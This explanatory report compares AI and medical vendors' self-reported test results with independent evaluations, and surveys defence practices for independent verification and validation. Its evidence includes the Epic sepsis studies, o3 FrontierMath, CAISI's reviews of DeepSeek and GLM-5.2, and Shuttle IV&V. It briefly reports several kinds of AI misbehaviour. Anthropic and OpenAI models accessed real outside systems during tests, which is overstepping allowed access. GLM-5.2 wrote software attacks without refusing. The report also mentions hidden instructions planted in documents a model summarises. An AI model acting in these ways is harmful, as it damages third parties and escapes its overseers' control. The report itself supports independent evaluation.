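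**Penalising false statements.** Grossman's argument needs a rule against lying, but that rule doesn't stop a seller from reporting only its genuine passes. If the seller must sign a statement that the report covers every test it ran, hiding a failure makes the statement false and so breaks the rule. The penalty has to account for the chance that the seller isn't caught. If one in ten hidden failures is discovered, the penalty must be more than ten times what the seller gains by hiding one.

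Grossman also considered products whose quality is hard to describe or check but whose failures are easy to see, and showed that a warranty can replace disclosure. The hospital's supplier might agree to pay for every unacceptable summary beyond four in a hundred. The hospital would learn more from that promise than from a longer test report, provided the two sides can agree on what counts as unacceptable and the supplier can afford to pay. A warranty works less well for a rare catastrophe, where the damage could exceed the supplier's assets.

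### The choice of questions

None of these remedies stops a seller from choosing an easy test. Suppose safe systems pass a test 95% of the time and unsafe ones pass it 90% of the time. The seller registers the test, runs it once, publishes everything and lets anyone repeat it. A pass still raises the probability of safety only from 50% to 51%. The 83% in the first example depended on unsafe systems usually failing, and a buyer can rarely check whether they do. In the hospital's case, the seller could register a test on short, tidy records and report the results honestly, and the hospital would still know little about how the product handles a patient with thirty years of notes.

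Preregistration helps only a little with this. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* says that preregistration doesn't guarantee that a test measures what it is supposed to measure (construct validity), though writing the plan down may help researchers notice when they drift from their original aim. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* concludes that no reform of method resolves the seller's conflict of interest. It proposes that independent evaluators judge the test's design, including whether it covers enough kinds of failure and has enough cases to support the claim. An outsider could do that from the registered plan, before the seller runs the test.

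## Do independent tests give different results from the vendor's?

Outsiders who test AI products often get lower scores than the vendors report, as expected if vendors choose flattering tests and report only their best results. But when outsiders repeat a vendor's own test under the same conditions, they usually get close to the vendor's number. Most of the gaps come from choices that an honest tester could make either way, such as which patients to include or how much computing power to allow.

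### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use the software. In 2018 Epic released a model to predict sepsis, an extreme response to infection. About one in three patients who die in hospital have sepsis. The model recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes, and the hospital decides how high the score must be to trigger an alert. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

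Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The data covered 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63.

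If the hospital had set the alert at a score of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays it flagged.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the university that the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US public health authorities, and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, though he didn't think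 its analysis was wrong. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection.

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. It said their threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, whereas ward staff would want a higher one. It added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

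The last point is fair, although a hospital would have to decide whether 38 alerts for each of those patients was too many. The complaint about the threshold is weaker. A higher threshold would have caused fewer false alarms, but it couldn't have lowered the share of cases the model missed (67%) or changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

Results from later tests of the first version varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports outside results ranging from 0.47 to 0.83, so at least one outside test matched Epic's best figure and another was worse than chance. Michigan's 0.63 was not an outlier, but it was a poor guide to what any other hospital would find.

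### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of statistical model, was meant to fix the earlier methodological problems, and can be retrained by each hospital on local records. In February 2025 Epic told outside researchers that the new version had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The old version, which ran in the background on the same patients, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84.

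This time the results supported the seller's figure. Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the critical 2021 study, also worked on this one, so it is hard to attribute the earlier result to hostility towards Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

The outside test agreed with Epic but was still useful because it reported more than the AUC. With the alert set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. The model also can't make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so on Epic's advice the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count those cases as missed, the model caught about 42% of sepsis cases there (60% of the remaining 70%).

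Staff were already acting on the new model's alerts during this study, which may make the model look more accurate than it is. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They ran the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, and compared its scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 under a definition meant for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.94 under one based on hospital quality reporting.

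The choice of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the three figures were 0.69, 0.75 and 0.84. The AUC for the same model at the same hospital group therefore ranges from 0.69 to 0.94, and a seller could truthfully quote any of these figures.

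### Epic's other tools

A famous failure might not be typical of a company's products, so it helps to look at outside tests of the others too. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) searched for all peer-reviewed outside tests of Epic's prediction tools. They found 22 studies, covering over 2.3 million patients, and compared their AUCs with those in Epic's own documents.

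| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUC | Outside AUC | Outside studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

The outside figure is lower in every row, but the size of the gap varies widely. Epic's figures for deterioration and intensive care were about right. Patel and colleagues count readmission as one of three tools that clearly fell short, but its gap is only 3 points and the rounded confidence intervals meet at 0.73.

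The choice of patients explains part of the gap for the tool that predicts death. Two of the three outside studies covered only cancer patients, many of whom were at high risk, and it's harder to rank people who are all very ill. The third study covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found an AUC of 0.82, about halfway between the cancer studies' results and Epic's figure. Patient choice doesn't explain the gap for the tool that predicts missed appointments, because the study of ordinary outpatients found a lower AUC (0.58) than the study of people with HIV (0.65).

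Patel and colleagues suggest several other reasons for the gaps, including changes over time and differences between hospitals. Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, and a model tends to do best on patients like those it learned from. None of this implies dishonesty. But nearly all of Epic's customers are hospitals it didn't train on, so the outside figures better predict how well a model will perform for a customer.

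### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

General-purpose models are harder to compare because developers can change both the model and the test conditions within weeks. The research institute Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved just over 25% of the problems, when other leading models had solved less than 2%, as Fortune (2025) noted. In Epoch's own test in April 2025, o3 scored about 10%, according to Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*.

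There are several innocent explanations for the difference. OpenAI tested a pre-release version of the model. Epoch AI adds, in its notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or let the model use more computing power on each problem. OpenAI's result might also come from an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

The difference in questions probably can't account for the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the later set of 290 contained all 180, those 45 answers would give o3 a score of 16% even if it solved none of the added problems. Evidence from another outside tester, the ARC Prize Foundation, supports the change of version as an explanation. The foundation runs a different reasoning test and found the released o3 significantly worse than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's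 o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. If the version change is the main explanation, OpenAI's 25% was an accurate score for a model that its customers never received.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions. Epoch was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would keep to itself. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known that OpenAI was paying.

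The Decoder reported that OpenAI had promised, though only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. The later test is some evidence that the company kept its promise, because a model that had memorised the solutions should have scored much more than 10%. Epoch lacked financial independence for this project, but the funding agreement left it free to publish results for any model, and it published a score that embarrassed its funder.

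Outside benchmarks can also contain errors. In June 2026 Epoch released a new edition of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Both o3 scores came from earlier editions.

### Confirming the score and lowering it

The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gives a cleaner comparison, because one outside tester ran the same model in two ways. OpenAI reported a score of 99.99% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, got 99.9% when it gave the model a particularly powerful harness (the set of tools a model can use during a test). It got 63% with the benchmark's standard harness, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). The same foundation confirmed OpenAI's score and produced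 one 37 points lower, so the gap was not due to the tester's independence.

OpenAI's own results were less stable than its launch announcement suggested. Its figure for how often Astra makes things up went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% in little more than a day. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and set-up, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card didn't give the number of questions in this test. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% is larger than chance would produce.

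The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, but about level with one released eight months earlier on CAISI's own set.

CAISI also reran one of DeepSeek's published tests, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and reproduced the company's score. The disagreement was therefore mainly about which tests to use. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's model scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a programming test that CAISI had written and never published, they scored 44% and 60%. These results could mean that DeepSeek picked benchmarks that suited its model, or that the model does better on questions that have been public for years.

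CAISI has no stake in DeepSeek, but it is an American agency comparing Chinese products with American ones, which is a reason to look closely at its choice of tests too. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well.

In July 2026 the agency examined another Chinese model, GLM-5.2 from the company Z.ai, and compared the developer's claims with its own findings. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI agreed that the model was probably the strongest downloadable one for coding when it came out. Z.ai had also placed the model's coding ability between that of two recent Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's unpublished programming test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI again reproduced the developer's scores, this time on two public benchmarks.

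CAISI tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, its resistance to hijacking and its safeguards, none of which Z.ai had published anything on. In one test, the model refused none of the ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software. A buyer who compared only the scores that both sides had reported would have missed these findings.

### Seventy-five comparisons from medicine

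These AI cases involve a few companies, while research on drugs and medical devices offers a much larger sample. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others.

The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favourable results and half had favourable conclusions, about 64% of sponsored studies would have favourable results and 67% favourable conclusions. The four papers available on harms were too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

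Reviewers of medical studies normally check for bias with a list of questions, such as whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, kept track of them afterwards, and reported every outcome they had planned to measure. Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies did as well as others on these points and better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who received which treatment. They concluded that industry sponsorship introduces a bias that the usual checks can't explain.

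Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways the researchers found that sponsors can influence a study, including how they frame the question, design the study, analyse the data and describe the conclusions. A checklist doesn't assess the choice of question, so a company could compare its drug with a weak rival, run the trial perfectly and pass every check. An AI company could similarly choose an easy benchmark.

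Some of the difference may arise because companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, which would succeed more often even with no bias. But this doesn't explain why sponsored studies were less likely than others to reach conclusions that agreed with their own results (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

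Nobody knows whether the effect is larger or smaller for AI. But drug companies usually have to register their trials, while AI companies face few such limits on what they test and report, so it would be surprising if AI companies were less biased.

### What developers are better placed to find

Developers can test a model before anyone is at risk from it. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and the Michigan study appeared in 2021. Epic released the second version in 2022, and the first large outside test across several health systems followed in 2026. Hospitals were using both versions in the meantime. If Epic hadn't tested them before release, there would have been no accuracy figures for those years.

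Developers also know how to get the best results from their systems. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. On a popular programming benchmark, CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', which CAISI attributes to differences in prompts, supporting software and computing budgets. An outsider's lower score may therefore mean that the outsider set the model up badly. This is a more serious problem in tests of dangerous abilities than in tests of usefulness, because a poor set-up would make the model look safer than it is.

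Some damaging facts come to light only because a developer looks for them. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached another company's real systems during testing. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three similar incidents, each affecting a different organisation (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*). When it announced this, Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the incident.

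Readers have good reason to believe an admission like this, because a company gains little by inventing a story that makes it look careless. They have less reason to assume the list is complete. When Anthropic made its announcement, nobody outside the company had checked its search, although it was discussing a review that would give METR, an independent evaluation group, access to the records.

### How far the cases can be trusted as a sample

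The 2021 sepsis study and the o3 result became well known because the gaps were large. Outside tests that match the seller's figure rarely make the news, so we can't use the famous cases to estimate how often sellers' figures are too high, or by how much on average. Patel and colleagues partly avoided this problem by searching for every published test, but they covered only one company. They suspect that researchers are less likely to publish poor results, in which case the true averages from outside tests would be even lower. CAISI's two reports cover two Chinese models.

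A better sample for AI would include every case where a developer and an outsider have both reported a result for the same model and benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* has 180 such pairs, but with so little detail that it would be hard to tell whether bias or a different set-up had caused any gap between the two results.

Even so, in most of these comparisons the seller's number was real but applied to conditions that the buyer didn't share. CAISI reproduced the scores that it checked, the ARC Prize Foundation's results came within a tenth of a point of OpenAI's, and Epic's figures for its second sepsis model were about right. Outright misreporting does seem to happen, though. Meta denied in 2025 that it had artificially raised the scores of its Llama 4 model, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" them.

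A hospital would therefore learn little about how a model performs on its own patients by repeating the seller's test. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to record a model's predictions at first without showing them to staff, and to measure its accuracy on local patients. The hospital in the earlier example could similarly run the record-summarising software on a few hundred of its own records, including the long and messy ones, and ask its clinicians to grade the summaries.

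## How does defence keep testers separate from builders?

A hospital that tries out a finished product can refuse to buy it, but by then it is usually too late to change the design. Armed forces and space agencies often order software before it is written, so they can pay a second organisation to check the work while the developer is still doing it. The United States has used this arrangement, called independent verification and validation (IV&V), since the 1960s. US law also requires troops to try out major weapons under realistic conditions. Both checks are harder to apply to an AI model that a company has already built and won't let outsiders inspect.

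### From rocket guidance to the Shuttle

*Software Verification and Validation* (Wallace and Fujii, 1989) traces independent verification and validation (IV&V) to a programming error that destroyed a Mariner space probe aboard an Atlas rocket in the early 1960s. The guidance program steered by the wrong radar data because of a misused hyphen. The US Air Force responded by requiring an independent review of the guidance equations and software for all future mission-critical launches.

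The practice spread to weapons. A 1970 Air Force regulation set up a compulsory certification programme for the software in nuclear weapon systems. A 1988 pamphlet on independent verification and validation covered any Air Force system that could kill or severely injure someone, or do more than $550,000 of damage. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1993 review of the Space Shuttle's software, reports that the Navy had one of its laboratories write software for its Trident submarines and a separate one check it.

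NASA began IV&V on the Shuttle in 1988, two years after the loss of Challenger. A failed seal caused the accident and software played no part, but the investigation raised wider questions about who was checking the Shuttle program's work. NASA describes its IV&V Program, established in 1993, as a direct result of recommendations by the presidential commission on the accident and the National Research Council. The program's facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, took over management of the Shuttle's IV&V in 1997.

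### What an IV&V team does

NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) starts the work before there is any code. Planning comes first, followed by checks on the system's concept documents and then on its requirements. During planning, the team also works out which functions would do the most harm if they failed, so that it can spend most of its time on them.

Easterbrook (1996) writes in *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes* that, at the requirements stage, the team has to ensure that the requirements are complete, consistent and valid. Later tests are a poor substitute for this step, because a program can pass every test of a requirement that was wrong.

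Wallace and Fujii describe the later stages. When the developer produces a design, the team traces each requirement to the part of the design that meets it. This exposes requirements that the designers forgot and functions that nobody asked for. The team also checks how the parts will exchange data and whether rounding errors could build up in the calculations.

Once there is code, the team checks whether one routine could overwrite another's data and whether the program will run fast enough and fit in memory. For critical software, it may even check the compiler, which turns the programmers' code into machine instructions.

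The developer and the users still run their own tests, and the IV&V team adds cases they would be unlikely to try. Because the team has studied the code, it can target weak points, including with data that breaks the stated requirements. At installation, it confirms that the delivered program is identical to the one it checked. After that, the team returns to the earlier steps whenever the program changes, because even a small change can have serious side effects.

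The Shuttle's IV&V contractor mostly studied proposed changes and the developer's own test results, as Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) explain in *Defect evolution in a product line environment*. It seldom ran the software itself. It reported each concern with a rating from 1, for a problem that could cause an explosion or loss of control, to 5, for matters such as programming style. Before each flight the contractor had to sign a statement that the software was ready, so its judgement formed part of the launch decision.

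Independent verification and validation (IV&V) covered 15 of the Shuttle's software functions in 1988 but only six from 1992 on, and concentrated on the most dangerous phases of flight, such as ascent and descent. Zelkowitz and Rus say some software was left out because funds were limited. A team that is free to choose what to examine may still lack the money to examine most of it.

### Five forms of IV&V

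The annex to IEEE's 2004 standard describes five ways to organise the work, and grades each on the three kinds of independence:

| Form | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
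| Embedded | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

(IEEE has since revised the standard, and the current edition is dated 2024.)

In the **classical** form, a separate organisation with its own people, managers and budget does the checking. The Navy's two laboratories are an example. IEEE says regulations generally require this form where an error could kill someone, end a mission or cause great financial or social loss.

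In the **modified** form, one organisation, the prime integrator, manages the whole project and hires both the developers and the checkers. The checkers report to an organisation that wants the project finished on time, which weakens their managerial independence. The Shuttle used this form, with NASA as the prime integrator.

IEEE considers checkers in the modified form financially independent because they have a separate budget. The National Academies took a stricter view, noting that the checkers get their funding and instructions from the same organisation as the developers. The stricter view seems right for the Shuttle. The developer had no control over the checking contractor's budget, but both budgets belonged to the Shuttle program, whose managers had schedules to meet.

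In the **integrated** form, the checkers have outside managers and funding but work beside the developers and attend their reviews. They can report a problem on the day they notice it, but they may start to share the developers' assumptions. An outside evaluator who works inside an AI company is closest to this form, as long as the company doesn't control the evaluator's budget or orders.

The **internal** form uses the developer's own staff, preferably people who did not write the software. They know the system well, but the development group controls their budget, and colleagues may press them to be lenient.

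In the **embedded** form, the checkers share the developers' managers, meetings and checklists, and mainly confirm that everyone followed the agreed procedures. AI researchers use the term "embedded evaluator" very differently, to mean someone who comes from outside.

Air Force officials told the National Academies that the further the checkers are from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings take to arrive. When a finding arrives late, programmers may have to redo months of work that depended on the mistake. The integrated form is meant to produce quick findings without giving the developer control of the checkers.

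### Does it work?

An early cost-benefit analysis for the Air Force was favourable to independent verification and validation (IV&V). Radatz carried it out in 1981 on four large military programs of 90,000 to 176,000 lines of code, according to Wallace and Fujii's summary. The IV&V teams reported 1,259 discrepancies, and found 50% to 89% of the errors before the developers' own testing began. Each error they found saved the programmers an estimated 1.3 to 6.1 hours.

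The savings depended heavily on when IV&V began. They came to between 92% and 180% of the cost of IV&V on projects where it started with the requirements, but only 20% to 28% where it started with the code. Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, cite an estimate that IV&V adds 10% to 18% to the cost of development. If it adds 15%, a project that started IV&V early would cost between 12% less and 1% more than it would without IV&V, and one that started it late would cost 11% to 12% more.

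These savings are estimates, since nobody built the same four programs without IV&V for comparison. Fujii worked for Logicon, a contractor that sold IV&V services, so some of the evidence for independent checking came from a vendor with an interest in the result.

NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory got a much less favourable result when it tried IV&V on two projects at the Goddard Space Flight Center. Both projects produced software for controlling satellites from the ground, and the laboratory compared them with two similar projects from shortly before. Page presented the results in *Methodology Evaluation* in 1981 and later published them with McGarry and Card in *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*.

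The laboratory had set seven measures of success in advance, and IV&V clearly met one of them. Among the errors found after programming started, the share that were requirements errors was 84% to 90% lower than on the earlier projects. This suggests that the checkers had already cleared up most of the ambiguous requirements.

The other measures showed little or no benefit. On the earlier projects, 18% and 23% of errors surfaced after acceptance testing began, compared with 16% and 18% on the projects with IV&V. Late errors were as expensive to fix as before. The finished software was no more reliable, and both IV&V projects had more errors in operation than average for such software.

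The two projects took about 85% more effort than the earlier pair. That figure probably overstates the effort IV&V adds, because the earlier pair seem to have needed unusually little. The laboratory's projects needed 1.7 staff-months of development per thousand lines of code on average, and the IV&V projects needed 2.2. Including the checkers' own time raises the IV&V figure to about 2.6, roughly 50% above the average, which is still a large increase for software that was no better.

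This result may not generalise, because with two projects on each side, one difficult customer or weak programmer could change it. Page said the laboratory was using the method for the first time and had made many mistakes. The checkers and developers also worked in different parts of the same contractor, an arrangement closer to IEEE's internal form than to its classical one. The projects were small, typically about eight staff-years, and Wallace and Fujii point out that the largest was just over half the size of the smallest in the Air Force study. Page still expected IV&V to pay for itself on larger projects, or on smaller ones that produced flight software.

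*Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) describes an experiment that NASA's Langley Research Center paid for. Two groups developed software from the same requirements, and only one had an independent verification and validation (IV&V) team. According to Arthur and Nance, that group found its errors a full phase earlier on average and needed half the effort to remove them. Its finished program was also substantially more robust.

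Arthur and Nance add that both groups did verification and validation, but only one group's was independent. If so, the experiment comes closer than the others to testing independence itself rather than the benefit of extra checking. But there was only one group of each kind, and one may simply have had better programmers. A statistical test across hundreds of errors can show that the two groups differed, but not that IV&V was the reason. Arthur also helped run the experiment, and the paper he wrote with Nance is subtitled "A Recipe for Failure", so it is a work of advocacy.

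Before 1988, nine errors of the most severe kind flew on Shuttle missions, three of them in code that never ran. Between 1988 and 1999 only one did, also in code that never ran. Zelkowitz and Rus found that 80 of the IV&V contractor's serious reports in that period led to proposed changes, 13 of them for problems that could have endangered a mission. IV&V cost $3 million to $3.5 million a year, about 3% of the software budget.

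The improvement cannot all be credited to IV&V. The pre-1988 software included the original system, whereas each later release changed only about 10% of the code, which left fewer chances to introduce errors. NASA and its developers were also improving their methods at the same time. The developers caught most of the faults. Across ten releases, the company that wrote the primary flight software recorded 1,095 defects, while the IV&V contractor raised 51 serious issues. NASA's IV&V facility also funded the study.

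The thirteen dangerous problems are better evidence, because each is a specific fault that the developer had not dealt with when IV&V raised it. Some would probably have been found anyway, but five of the most severe were found after the developer had released the software to NASA, when relatively few checks remained before launch.

NASA's later claims are harder to judge. The acting director of the IV&V facility told SpaceNews that its engineers had caught 248 flaws in six years that could have led to the loss of a mission. IEEE warns that a high count may mean that the checkers are good, that the developers are careless, or both. *Rocket science and big money*, an online critique, notes that NASA based its estimates of the money saved on the hypothetical cost of fixing the same defects without IV&V, and had no data on what they actually cost to fix.

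The studies agree most that independent checkers found mistakes and ambiguities in requirements early, even at Goddard, where little else went well. They agree less on whether the checking made the finished product safer. Whether independent checking is worth paying for also depends on how serious a failure would be. Goddard could tolerate errors that would have killed a Shuttle crew, because engineers can correct ground software after launch.

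### Testing by the people who will use the weapon

IV&V usually takes place while a system is being built, and it relies heavily on documents and code. American weapons also go through two kinds of physical test. Developmental testing checks whether the system meets its specification, and the contractor is closely involved because its engineers need the results to fix the design. Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can use the system effectively in realistic combat conditions, so the contractor's help could distort the results. For example, a radar that works well with the manufacturer's engineers beside it may not work for a tired crew of recruits.

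Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. Each armed service has its own testing agency, separate from the officials who manage the purchase. The Director oversees these agencies and must approve their plans before a major test begins. By law, the Director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense, without any other official reviewing the report first, and also sends Congress an annual report. A major weapon programme can't go beyond a low initial rate of production until it has completed operational testing.

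The law (section 4171 of title 10 of the US Code) bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct these tests on major programmes, with one exception. If the military plans to have them operate, maintain or support the system in combat, they may do the same job in the test. This makes the test more realistic, because the troops get the same help they would have in war. The law also restricts the use of advisers who helped to develop the system. An assessment based only on computer models or on the programme's own documents doesn't legally count as an operational test.

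The Director therefore has strong managerial independence, and Congress can learn of a bad result even if the service that wants the weapon would rather keep it quiet. Financial independence is weaker. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and said such a small office might not be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

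Both could be partly right. An office can do unnecessary work, and the order did not change the Director's legal powers. But the power to approve test plans is less useful without enough people to read them. The savings are also much easier to count than any faults missed as a result. The law protects the Director's access to the Secretary better than it protects the size of the Director's staff, and the Secretary who received the reports was also able to halve the office.

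### Military rules for AI

The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, applies both kinds of check to AI. The 2023 version requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational testing. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. If a system later changes, the department must test it again to make sure the change hasn't weakened its safety features. Retesting is important for a system that includes a learned model, because retraining can alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the update.

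The directive covers weapons, but much military AI does other work, such as summarising reports or planning deliveries. A language model that the military buys by subscription would not normally count as a major weapon programme, so the law that keeps contractors out of operational tests would not apply to it. The buyer could still choose to exclude the seller from its trials.

Britain's rules are broader. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that covers more than weapons and applies from planning to disposal. It makes senior officers responsible for how their parts of the ministry use AI. This gives them a reason to ask suppliers for evidence, but it doesn't by itself provide an outside check.

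British defence projects have a separate tradition of independent safety auditors. The contractor or project team writes the safety case, and an auditor from outside that team checks whether the safety work followed the plan and whether the evidence supports the safety case. The auditor usually reviews other people's tests instead of running new ones, much as the Shuttle's IV&V contractor did. Either the ministry or the main contractor can hire the auditor, so auditors with the same title may differ in financial independence.

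### When the supplier won't open the system

IV&V and safety audits both assume that the checker can see how the developer built the system, but with AI the checker often can't. *AI Assurance for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) says that British security bodies need industry's help to keep up with the technology, because the government lacks the skills and money to do so alone. When a body outsources part of the work, it can lose direct oversight of design and development. The brief summarises a longer report from CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute.

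IV&V has its best record in correcting requirements, and this is where an agency loses most when it buys a general-purpose model. The developer wrote the requirements years earlier for millions of other customers, so the agency had no chance to correct them. The agency should still set requirements for its own use of the model, but if the model doesn't meet them, the agency has reason to reject or restrict it, and the developer can no longer fix the mismatch cheaply.

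That longer report, CETaS's *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024), proposes a framework for this situation, centred on a standard system card on which the supplier documents legal, supply-chain, performance, security and ethical matters. The Alan Turing Institute says the framework is meant to help suppliers and national security customers communicate openly, so that everyone understands the risks. Because the card is standard, missing answers are easy to notice. If a supplier won't say where its training data came from, the agency knows that question is open and can limit how it uses the system. But the supplier fills in most of the card, so the agency needs some other way to check the answers.

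Engineers faced a version of this problem long before modern AI, when they wanted to reuse software whose design documents were missing. Another annex to IEEE's standard lists what a checker can do without those documents. It calls for special care if the software was part of a different kind of system or served different users, or if nobody knows what the original users needed. All three conditions can apply to a general-purpose AI model.

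Suppose a defence ministry wants a language model to summarise intelligence reports, but the supplier won't share the weights or training data. IEEE lists the alternatives roughly in order of preference.

The ministry could begin by running the model on many of its own reports and checking the summaries. This tests the actual product on the actual task without involving the supplier. IEEE warns that such tests miss any fault that doesn't show in the outputs. A model might summarise ten thousand reports well and still fail on a rare type of report, or when an enemy has hidden instructions in the text. The ministry could reduce the damage with what IEEE calls limit checks, which are software around the model that rejects unacceptable results. For example, the software could flag any summary that names a place the original report doesn't mention. Limit checks can't cover every situation, but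 they work without any knowledge of the model's internals.

The ministry could also study the supplier's test results and interview the supplier's engineers, who may know of weaknesses that the ministry would take months to find. However, IEEE notes that neither method is a totally independent analysis, and that both are limited by what the developer recorded or remembers. Both are also fully open to selective reporting.

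Another source of evidence is the model's record with other customers. That record comes from real use, but the other customers may be nothing like the ministry. A model that works well for insurance companies has rarely handled deliberately deceptive sources. Users' impressions can also be wrong, particularly of summaries, because a reader who relies on a summary may never discover what it left out.

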